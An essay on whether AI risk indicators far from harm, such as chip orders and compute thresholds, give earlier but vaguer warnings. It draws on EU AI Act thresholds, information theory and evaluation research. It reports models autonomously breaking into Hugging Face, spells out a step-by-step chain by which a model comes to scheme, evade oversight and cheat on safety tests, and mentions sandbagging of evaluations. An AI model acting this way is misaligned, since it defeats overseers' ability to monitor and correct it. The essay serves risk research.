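# Causal distance between input indicators and dangerous AI capabilities

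## The chain from chips to harm and what makes a warning vague

People who worry about dangerous AI look for signs of it by counting computer chips and data centres, testing finished models, or collecting reports of damage. A common claim is that the further a sign is from the harm, the earlier and vaguer its warning.

A large order for AI chips gives an early but vague warning. When a company orders several hundred thousand chips, anyone who reads the business news knows, months or years ahead, that a larger model has become possible, but not whether the company will train one, what it could do, or whom it might harm. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted on their own outside a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The culprit, the victim and the kind of harm were clear, but nobody had any time to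 prepare. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

An *indicator* is something people watch because it changes before, or along with, the event they worry about. An *input indicator* measures what goes into AI development, such as chips, spending or computation. *Lead time* is the time between an indicator's signal and the event. *Causal distance* is the number of links between the indicator and the harm, each with its own sources of variation. A source of variation is anything that can make two cases with the same beginning turn out differently. For example, two companies with identical chips may train very different models.

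### Five links and the time between them

The usual picture of the chain from chips to harm has five links: chips and compute, training loss, benchmark scores, deployed capability, and harm. *Upstream* means nearer the chips, and *downstream* means nearer the harm.

Compute is an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations a second does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on around 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed that would be more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another, and at 30% of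 full speed the total is nearer 2 × 10^25.

Outsiders can observe much of this link. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tracks the largest American data centres using satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. For each site it records when land clearing starts, when the first live electrical load appears and when the site reaches one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear plant. These estimates are rough. Epoch assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless cooling or power equipment is still missing, and a site's true cooling capacity may be double or half of what Epoch's model estimates. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out how much compute a particular training run uses. The developer knows, and the cloud company that rents out the chips may know too.

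The time between a developer getting chips and deploying a model depends on how it gets them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a lead time of roughly zero for renting chips, half a year for buying tens of thousands of them, one to two years for building a data centre, two to three for a very large one, and four to five for a new chip factory. Epoch measures lead time from planning a project to deploying the model, so it is the most warning an outside observer could get, and only if they learned of the plan on the first day. For the giant sites that Epoch tracks, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports times outside that range at both ends. xAI,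 Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while the average American wait for a power connection is four years.

The next step is training, which has two stages. In *pre-training*, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. *Training loss* is the model's average error on this task, so lower is better. *Validation loss* is the same error on text the developer has held back from training. *Post-training* is further work to make the model useful, such as training it on chosen examples or rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers. It also uses compute, and a user can often get a better answer by using more.

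Usually only the developer sees the loss fall during a training run, starting from its first hours. The final loss is known when pre-training ends, which for GPT-4 was after about three months. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that the developer would do better to start later. On the current trend, leading developers will reach that limit around 2027.

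A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which people score models. The developer can get a score within days of knowing the loss, and can test partly trained versions earlier. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. A commenter in the online discussion *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* estimates that GPT-4 was released seven months after pre-training ended, but could only narrow the hidden period of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to between two and nine months. Some of that time goes to post-training, so the released model differs somewhat from the one whose loss the developer knew in the first month.

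*Deployed capability* is what a model can do in use, with its tools, users and computing budget. Researchers study it through trials of *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with the system than without it, and developers study it through their own logs. A company's staff may use a model long before its customers do, and the legal scholar Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's rules may cover models that never go on sale. The capability later spreads as other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall capability index. A separate comparison, *How far behind are open models*, finds a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are mostly private.

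Harm shows up as money lost, systems broken into or people hurt, and victims, police and regulators keep the records. Nobody has a typical figure for the delay between a capability's deployment and its first serious harm. The delay was about as short as possible in the Hugging Face case, but it may be years if the misuse depends on a skilled and willing person coming along.

For a company that starts with bare land, the delays that have figures add up to between 20 months and nearly six years. The low end is a year to build, three months to train, one month to release and four months for open models to catch up. The high end is 3.6 years, nine months, seven months and ten months for the same steps. This range assumes the company waits for its new site, but in practice it will go on training with the chips it already has.

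### Whether, which, when and from whom

A warning can be vague about four different things: whether harm will come at all, which harm, when, and from whom. *Specificity*, as used here, is how narrowly a signal fixes those four. (Statisticians use the word for something else.)

A warning based on Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building, would be very precise about who the harm might come from, because the owner is known years in advance. It would be less precise about when. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts the first phase for January 2028 and gives no clear date for completion, while the institute's work on lead times puts the full cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. The warning would not indicate which harm to expect, since the same chips can train a chatbot, a coding agent or a model of proteins, or just answer customers' questions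 all day. It would be barely more informative about whether any harm will occur.

A high score on a test of hacking skill is nearly the reverse. It largely identifies the kind of harm, but if open models match the score within four to ten months, almost anyone could eventually do the hacking. The upstream sign is therefore more specific about who might cause the harm, and the claim that warnings get vaguer with distance seems to fit "which" and "whether" better than "from whom".

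It is also slightly unfair to compare any of these with a report of actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face scores perfectly on all four questions because it had already happened and was not a forecast. It can still serve as an indicator of the next incident, but a vague one, because it doesn't show which company's models will do something similar, or when.

### False alarms, misses and the legal use of compute

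An indicator can be wrong by signaling an event that doesn't follow (a *false alarm*) or by giving no signal before an event that does happen (a *miss*).

Inputs such as compute tend to produce false alarms rather than misses because they are necessary for a capability but not sufficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous skill can emerge only from training runs above a certain size, that developers carry out 100 such runs in a year, and that four of them produce the skill. Someone who raises the alarm at every large run will be wrong 96 times and will miss nothing. In practice, false alarms can easily arise because companies spend compute on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models before the run that yields a named product, as Epoch AI describes. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft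 site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

Misses stay rare only while the input is necessary. If better methods produce the same capability with less compute, dangerous models start to appear below the threshold.

Regulators have drawn such a line in law. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule requires scrutiny of a model. The main one in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. By the estimate above, GPT-4 was already over this threshold in 2023.

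According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Large runs require planning and an allocation of chips, so a company can usually tell before training begins that it will cross the threshold. The threshold therefore also gives the regulator an early signal, months before any benchmark score.

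The law allows both kinds of error to be corrected. When there is a false alarm, the provider can argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can release the model from the extra duties. The Commission can also correct a miss by designating a model that falls below the threshold. False alarms do fairly little harm when they only trigger a closer look, which is why Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter and not to decide which safeguards a model needs. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

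It isn't settled which compute counts towards the total. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute, and other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Their figures are from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into post-training. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. An indicator that rises by 1% while capability improves that much will miss some capability gains. Inference isn't counted at all, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the European, American and British regimes attaches any duty to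 it.

In September 2026, Ansari listed the 10^25 figure as still in force and its American counterpart, a reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP under a 2023 executive order, as revoked. The European duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information or access to a model, having it withdrawn from the market, or fining the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect.

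The threshold dates from 2023. The Commission must adjust it as technology changes, and France and Germany pushed for a higher one, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The longer the threshold stays the same, the more ordinary the models above it become, and the less a notification helps identify which of them warrant concern.

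Hardly anyone disputes that input indicators give early but vague warnings, but people disagree about why. Some attribute the vagueness to distance itself, because every link between chips and harm adds variation of its own. On this view, an input indicator will give vague warnings however carefully people build it. Others attribute it to the indicators now in use, such as a single raw total of FLOP, and hold that better-designed ones could be both early and specific. Still others argue that there is no single chain along which to measure distance, because AI can reach the same capability or the same harm by many routes.

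## The case that distance itself makes warnings vaguer

Corporate risk managers sorted warning signs by their distance from the damage years before regulators began measuring compute in FLOP. Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010) describe one method in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, a paper for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five American accounting and finance associations. A firm starts from a loss it has already suffered, traces the events that led to it back to a root cause, and then looks for something to measure at each point. The closer an indicator is to the root cause, they write, the more likely managers are to have time to act.

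Their main example is a company that fears breaking a debt covenant, a promise to a lender such as keeping income above some multiple of the interest due. Intermediate events come before a breach, such as a few months of falling sales, a cash shortage or heavier use of credit lines. A manager who watches these can open talks with the lender before the breach, though perhaps not long before. Their suggested indicators of the conditions that make sales fall are customers' financial reports, economic conditions, input prices, labour problems, plant capacity and the loss of key staff. These change earlier, so they leave more time.

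Beasley and colleagues claim only that more distant indicators give more lead time, but their example also shows why those indicators give vaguer warnings. When a company is using up its last credit line, a covenant breach is one of very few things that can happen next. When input prices rise, the company may breach its covenant, or it may pass the cost on to customers, or prices may fall again by the spring. The method also tends to obscure this, because working backwards from one breach identifies the conditions that came before it but not the years in which the same conditions led to no breach. A firm can therefore learn an early indicator's lead time without learning how often it gives false alarms.

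Teixeira, Simpson and Kemp, consultants writing for the Cutter Consortium, place early ("leading") and late ("lagging") indicators on a continuum, according to how close each is to the bad event in its chain of causes. For example, the frequency of a known precursor to accidents leads the accident rate but lags compliance with the rules meant to prevent both. They also advise firms to reserve red alerts for probable losses, because managers who see too many alarms stop reacting to them. If distant indicators are vague, this advice is in tension with COSO's, because the indicators that leave the most time to act are also the most likely to wear managers out.

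One way round this is to choose a response that costs little. In another of COSO's examples, a chain of buffet restaurants watches petrol prices and oil futures, because families eat out less when fuel leaves them with less spare money. When prices trend upward, the chain advertises its cheaper options, and it loses little if customers keep coming anyway.

### Compute as a first filter

Writers on AI regulation also order indicators by causal distance, and they conclude that more distant indicators give vaguer warnings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things on which a regulator or company could set a limit: training compute, the model's capabilities, and risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. It calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able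 and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. It describes training compute as "even further removed" from risk, because compute is a proxy for capability.

Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and capability to trigger safety measures, which can include a pause. Ideally, risk estimates would determine what is acceptable, as they do in American aviation, where the limit for failures that prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion flight hours. Although risk is the measure closest to the harm, they consider AI risk estimates too unreliable for such decisions, partly because a general-purpose technology can cause harm in so many ways. They therefore want companies to rely mainly on capability.

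Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for the same reason: it correlates imperfectly with loss, as loss does with capability and capability with risk. They still defend it as a first filter, mostly because regulators have few good alternatives before a model exists. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data, so precautions against theft can start on the first day of a large run. Capability tests can't start until there is a model to test. They are also hard to do well, since small changes in a question can change a model's answers, it is hard to prove that a model lacks a skill, and a developer could make its model do badly on purpose. A developer who cuts compute to avoid regulation, by contrast, generally ends up with a weaker model. Cloud companies can confirm the compute figure without seeing the model, and the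 cost of compute (about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, by their 2024 estimate) keeps most small developers below the threshold.

From this they derive a rule for matching indicators with obligations. A crude indicator should trigger only cheap and provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator or running tests, while a closer one can trigger expensive duties that are harder to undo. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. EU law likewise requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

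Later proposals mostly keep the order. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would sort AI systems into three tiers, from teaching tools that anyone can download to frontier systems for vetted organisations. They list training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities as measures of capability, "in increasing order of fidelity and cost". In their scheme, a huge training run can move a system into a stricter tier, but a small one does not qualify it for a looser tier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts compute thresholds, if at all, only as a cheap first screen, partly because compute does not capture how a model spreads through the economy. Ansari objects that the thresholds ignore inference but still considers them a useful pre-screen.

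Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, sorts them into those who favour the thresholds if regulators design them well, those who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside a measure closer to the risk. The paper treats data on how people use a released model as the opposite of compute, since these data can measure risk well but are hard to collect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reward-based training and computation at the time of use now matter more. It also credits imperfect proxies with being easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

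Everyone in these disputes seems to place compute far from the harm, and they disagree about what to do with such a distant proxy. Their agreement isn't wholly independent, because Koessler co-wrote two of these papers. It also rests largely on the inference that compute must be a crude proxy because several imperfect correlations separate it from harm. That inference is plausible, but a general law that distance makes warnings vaguer would need a proof.

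### Information lost along a chain

Information theory has one, under certain conditions. *Mutual information*, written I(X;Z), measures how much a person's uncertainty about Z falls, on average, when they learn X. The usual unit is the bit, and the figure is zero if X and Z are unrelated. Now suppose that X affects Z only through Y, so that someone who already knows Y would learn nothing more about Z from X. Mathematicians write this as X → Y → Z and call it a Markov chain. X could be training compute, Y the capability of the model and Z the harm. The *data-processing inequality* is then:

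I(X;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z)

Compute cannot carry more information about the harm than capability does. IISc's *Lecture 25*, from the Indian Institute of Science, has the theorem in the form I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). A Markov chain also runs backwards, so the version above follows from it. There is a short proof too. The information that X and Y together carry about Z splits in two ways:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

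The vertical bar means "given", so I(X;Z|Y) is the information compute adds about the harm for someone who already knows the capability. By assumption it is zero, so I(Y;Z) equals I(X;Z) plus I(Y;Z|X). The added term, I(Y;Z|X), cannot be negative. It is the extra information about the harm that someone would gain by learning the capability as well as the compute, which is what they lose by relying on compute alone.

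No formula can overcome this limit, because applying a formula to X only adds another link to the chain. An index computed only from chip counts, however clever, cannot contain more information than the chip counts do. This is the strongest reason to think that vagueness comes from distance rather than clumsy design. The limit does depend on what X includes, though, and might be higher if X also included the training data or the purpose of the run.

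The inequality allows for zero loss, so it doesn't prove that every link loses information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) covers cases in which some loss is certain. If a link has a finite number of possible inputs and noise can confuse any two of them, the link loses at least a fixed fraction of the information that reaches it. Along a single chain, the maximum fractions that can survive each link multiply together. If a link passes on a yes or a no and gets it wrong 10% of the time, at most 64% of the information gets through, and at most 17% gets through four such links.

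Suppose that every quantity is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and that all the relationships are linear with bell-curve noise. If X and Y have correlation ρ₁, the best guess of X given Y is ρ₁Y. If Y and Z have correlation ρ₂, the best guess of Z given Y is ρ₂Y. On this scale, the correlation between X and Z is the average of X times Z. X and Z vary independently once Y is fixed, so this average equals the average of ρ₁Y × ρ₂Y, which is ρ₁ρ₂ because the average of Y² is 1. Ben-Gurion University's *Solutions to Homework Set #4* has this derivation. Repeating it shows that, for a chain of any length, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations between neighboring quantities.

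Four steps lead from chips to harm. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.9, an invented and probably generous figure. The square of the correlation between an indicator and harm is the variance explained, or the share of the variation in harm that goes along with variation in the indicator. The right-hand column of the table changes only the correlation between deployed capability and harm, lowering it to 0.5.

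| Indicator | Steps to harm | Correlation with harm | Variance explained | Variance explained if the last step is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | 4 | 0.66 | 43% | 13% |
| Training loss | 3 | 0.73 | 53% | 16% |
| Benchmark scores | 2 | 0.81 | 66% | 20% |
| Deployed capability | 1 | 0.90 | 81% | 25% |

Even the 43% figure somewhat overstates how well compute predicts. A forecaster who knows the compute still makes errors about 75% as large as those of a forecaster who knows nothing, compared with 44% for one who knows the deployed capability.

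If the last step is weak, every indicator is poor, and a regulator who tests deployed models instead of counting chips gains only 12 percentage points of explained variance. If the weak step were the one between chips and loss, compute would still explain 13%, but loss would explain 53%, so moving one step downstream would be worthwhile. A long chain can also preserve more information than a short one. With four steps that each have a correlation of 0.99, compute would explain 92% of the variance in harm, more than deployed capability explains from one step away at 0.9. So the theorem ranks indicators along the same chain, but the number of steps is a bad guide to how vague any of them is.

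### How uncertain delays add up

A warning can also be vague about when the harm will come. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it takes an average of 12 months to get from the arrival of chips to a trained model, 6 more until outsiders see benchmark scores, 3 more until wide deployment and 9 more until the first serious harm. The standard deviations, which measure the typical spread around each average, are 4, 3, 2 and 8 months.

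The average delays add up, and so do their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) if the delays are independent. A warning from chips therefore comes on average 30 months before the harm, give or take √(16 + 9 + 4 + 64), or about 9.6 months. The final training loss gives 18 months of warning, give or take 8.8, benchmark scores give 12, give or take 8.2, and deployment gives 9, give or take 8.

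The warning from chips is vaguer, as the claim predicts, but only by 1.6 months, and it arrives 21 months earlier. For someone who has to prepare, that is a very good bargain. Suppose a government needs six months to get ready. If the delays follow a bell curve, the harm will arrive too soon in more than a third of cases when the government waits for deployment, and in fewer than one in a hundred when it acts on the chips. (The bell curve is a rough fit for the delay after deployment, since it would put some of the harm before the deployment.)

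The delay between deployment and harm contributes 64 of the 93 units of variance in the warning from chips. If a regulator knew exactly how long it takes to get from chips to a trained model, the warning's standard deviation would fall only from 9.6 months to 8.8. Halving the standard deviation of the delay between deployment and harm would reduce the warning's to 6.7 months. Researchers who want more precise early warnings might therefore do better to study how misuse follows deployment than to track construction sites more closely.

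The result depends on the delays being independent. If a slow developer is slow at everything, the delays rise and fall together, and the spread of the warning from chips could reach 17 months. Delays can also offset each other. If someone plans to use a model to disrupt an election, the date of the harm is more or less fixed, so a late start at the data centre leaves less time between deployment and harm. With a correlation of −0.5 between the first delay and the last, the spread of the warning from chips falls to 7.8 months, compared with 8 from deployment, so the more distant indicator is slightly less vague about timing. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the deployment date no longer contains all the useful information in the earlier date. Using both dates would reduce the spread to about 7.4 months.

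### Conditions for the theorem

The data-processing inequality has no exceptions where its conditions hold, so any dispute about AI has to be about the conditions.

This limit assumes that X affects Z only through Y. That probably isn't true of chips, because companies use them to run models as well as to train them. A developer with a very large data centre can run far more copies of a model, which the model's benchmark score doesn't reflect. Knowing the developer's compute would therefore help someone predict the likely scale of harm even if they already knew the score. The 2015 paper on strong inequalities extends the limit to networks with several paths. If each noisy point in the network is removed at random, with a probability equal to the fraction of information it loses, the limit is the chance that at least one path from start to finish stays open. For a single path with two noisy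 points that each let half the information through, the limit is 25%. Adding a second, separate path of the same kind raises it to 44%, so an early indicator could do better than a single chain would allow.

The theorem also compares the true quantities, not people's measurements of them, so an exact measurement of something distant can be more useful than a poor measurement of something close. Koessler and colleagues place little trust in risk estimates, which suggests that this may be true for AI. The theorem requires the causal chain to run in one direction, which it would not if fear of an attack led companies or governments to buy more chips.

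Anyone comparing two indicators must also hold the harm fixed. The accident rate, for example, is very close to individual injuries but a long way from leaks and explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Teixeira and colleagues describe how BP had been managing personal safety well, using indicators such as the accident rate, but managers relied on these so heavily that they were unaware of the risk of leaks and explosions.

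A similar switch, from the developer to the attacker, may partly explain why chip orders seem to be an exception to the rule, showing precisely who might cause harm. The owner of a data centre is the company that will train a model there, so a chip order identifies the developer. But if the model's weights become public, the person who causes the harm may be a stranger who downloaded them, and the chip order reveals almost nothing about that person.

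The theorem puts a bound on information but doesn't limit lead time. Upstream indicators come earlier because causes come before effects, and how much earlier depends on the delays. The inequality also compares X with Y as if both were available. On the day a company orders its chips, there is no model to test, so compute is the only indicator the regulator has. Waiting for capability results would bring better information, but a regulator can't tell from the theorem whether it would come soon enough to be useful. Heim and Koessler's filter mostly avoids the choice between acting early and waiting, because the regulator uses compute first and capability tests later.

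## The case that the vagueness comes from how indicators are built

Regulators like a single FLOP total because it is easy to calculate and check, but neither advantage has much to do with harm. Some researchers therefore think today's early warnings are vague because people watch whatever is easy to count. They expect that better indicators, available on the same day as the FLOP total, could be much more specific.

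Tests for biological weapons risk, which are further downstream, follow a similar pattern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Most existing tests cover the knowledge an attacker needs for planning and for part of one later stage, and written questions are easier to set and mark than tests of practical skill. The two stages with the most serious potential consequences depend on hands-on skill and physical delivery, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them.

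### Exact measurements of distant things

The data-processing inequality ranks compute below true capability as an indicator, but nobody observes true capability. A regulator sees a benchmark score, which measures it imperfectly, and the inequality doesn't rank compute against that score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer measures its compute exactly, that compute correlates 0.8 with capability, and that capability correlates 0.9 with harm. Correlations multiply along a chain, so compute correlates 0.72 with harm. If a benchmark correlates only 0.6 with true capability, it correlates 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, with harm. Compute then explains 52% of the variation in harm and the benchmark 29%, so compute is the better indicator even though it is more distant from harm. It is also available months earlier.

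The 0.9 appears in both products and cancels out, so the benchmark beats compute only if its correlation with true capability is above 0.8, no matter how much closer to the harm it seems. If the benchmark's errors are unrelated to compute, the two indicators together explain 57% of the variance in harm, five points more than compute alone.

The 0.6 is invented, but real benchmarks have similar weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges that developers often don't check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Scores also vary between runs, and companies administer the same benchmark differently.

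A benchmark can be vague because it is a bad measurement, and better design could fix that. Better design may also help further upstream, where the warning comes earliest, but that depends on what people could record there instead.

### Abilities that must come first

One proposal is to test for *precursory capabilities*, the abilities a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research adapted the idea from event trees, the diagrams nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. They call each precursor a "but for" skill, because the dangerous act is impossible without it. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to know how to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and a knowledge of how locks work. Before any of this, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault.

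Their main AI example is *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developers' goals. The chain starts with a model that can reason about itself and achieve goals. Next, the model can recognise that people can affect it and that it may be under some kind of oversight. It can then work out exactly which oversight measures apply, and that its goals differ from those of the people in charge. After that, it can reason that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals, so it needs to evade or disable the oversight. Only then can it act covertly or lie about its goals and abilities, first under ordinary oversight and later under strong oversight. At the end of the chain, it can cheat on safety tests without anyone noticing.

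Suppose testers find that a new model can work out which oversight applies to it, but cannot work out that being discovered would threaten its goals. They would know which harm to prepare for and roughly how many steps remain before any model could scheme. If every step is necessary, a model that lacks one cannot scheme, so the tests produce false alarms but no misses. Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as internal tests reveal it. Reports have sometimes come much later. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish the system card, which describes its safety tests, until 8 August.

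The thief example also shows a weakness of the approach. Burglary requires good eyesight and steady hands, but so do most other things people do, so finding them is no reason to worry. Lock-picking is a much better sign, and it comes later. Similarly, a model's ability to reason about itself is a poor sign that it will scheme. Even in a chain that researchers built to be specific, an observer learns least from the earliest precursors, as people who blame distance for the vagueness would expect.

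The precursor must also be necessary for the dangerous capability, and so must passing the precursor test. In May 2024, Apollo Research wrote tests of two abilities it considered necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports the results of running both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test and at three levels of difficulty. For many pairs of cut-off scores, some models scored below the precursor cut-off but above the scheming cut-off. These are misses, which a necessary precursor should rule out. The easy versions of the precursor tests had some predictive value, while the hard versions had none or were misleading.

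One of the hard tests shows how this can happen. A model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbled the word, so the model had to notice this and edit the filter's list. The easy version explained the filter. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check whether something had changed their output, and they scored zero. They may have had the ability but missed one odd insight. Apollo also suspects that its scheming tests partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme, which a test of ability can't predict.

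Apollo judged the precursor tests clearly inadequate for high-stakes decisions and advised evaluators to measure the dangerous capability directly wherever possible. This advice is discouraging for anyone hoping for earlier warnings, because a direct test detects a capability only once it exists. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one small set of tests that Apollo itself considers flawed.

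Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, had more success. They guessed that long tasks depend on traits such as persistence and adaptability, and wrote short, simple tests of them. Scores on an adaptability test correlated 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, in which AI systems fix real software problems, and three other short tests correlated above 0.8. Scores on one test of about ten steps also tracked scores on tests that take hundreds. Their method predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large margins of error. SWE-bench measures ability alone, which may be why it was easier to predict than scheming. Because it is also only a benchmark, the result shows that a short test can replace a longer one, but not yet that a precursor can warn of harm.

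Experts can also be wrong about which steps are necessary. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of thinking up new biological threats but still helps an attacker in ways that nobody tested. People can also combine two models that each fail a different test. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, an attacker can get into a network either by phishing (tricking someone into giving access) or through a software flaw. If each works half the time, independently, an attacker who tries both gets in 75% of the time, and one with no skill at phishing still gets in 50% of the time. Phishing is therefore not a precursor, and the step that is one, getting in by some means, covers an enormous range of skills.

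In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) responds to the objection that experts will never agree on a list of precursors, or will agree too late, since an international standard usually takes about three years. He suggests that companies start with the undisputed parts and let the Frontier Model Forum settle a first version. That would save time, but agreeing on a list wouldn't have fixed Apollo's filter test, because the problem was the test itself.

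### Benchmarks that predict uplift

A second way to sharpen an indicator is to choose it by its record. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, start from uplift, which they define as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI system ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the system. Trials that measure uplift can take months to plan, run and analyse, too long to repeat for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to run trials on some models, collect the benchmark scores of the same models, and fit an equation:

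U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that reflects how much uplift has tended to change with that score. The developer of a new model enters its scores and gets a forecast of uplift. People run another trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passes a set limit. Each kind of harm gets its own equation. The one for biological weapons might combine graduate-level biology exams with a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions, while the one for hacking might combine coding tests with tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). In the invented example above, the equation would use whichever mixture of benchmarks correlates best with the thing that matters, instead of a single benchmark that correlates 0.6 with it.

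The published trials don't provide enough data to fit such an equation well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations on harmful tasks, but only five have a published uplift ratio. Those five give nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, all for biological tasks that differ between evaluations. With several benchmarks in the equation, very different sets of weights would fit nine points about equally well.

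Their standard for safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones is also lenient. They suggest that a stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variance in results on similar tasks, which means a correlation above 0.5, but their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of only 0.25, or about 6% of the variance.

Where trials are missing, experts can estimate how benchmark scores relate to harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model that could do that task but nothing harder. The baseline probability without AI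 was 25%. The experts' estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. The experts disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues recommended building benchmarks to match the steps of a risk model from the start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the method to nine kinds of attack. For each, human and simulated experts use benchmark scores to estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

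The equation can only be as accurate as the uplift estimate entered into it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI systems were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on real laboratory work and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range that included no gain. Benchmarks chosen to predict uplift on the computer-based problems would greatly overstate uplift in the laboratory.

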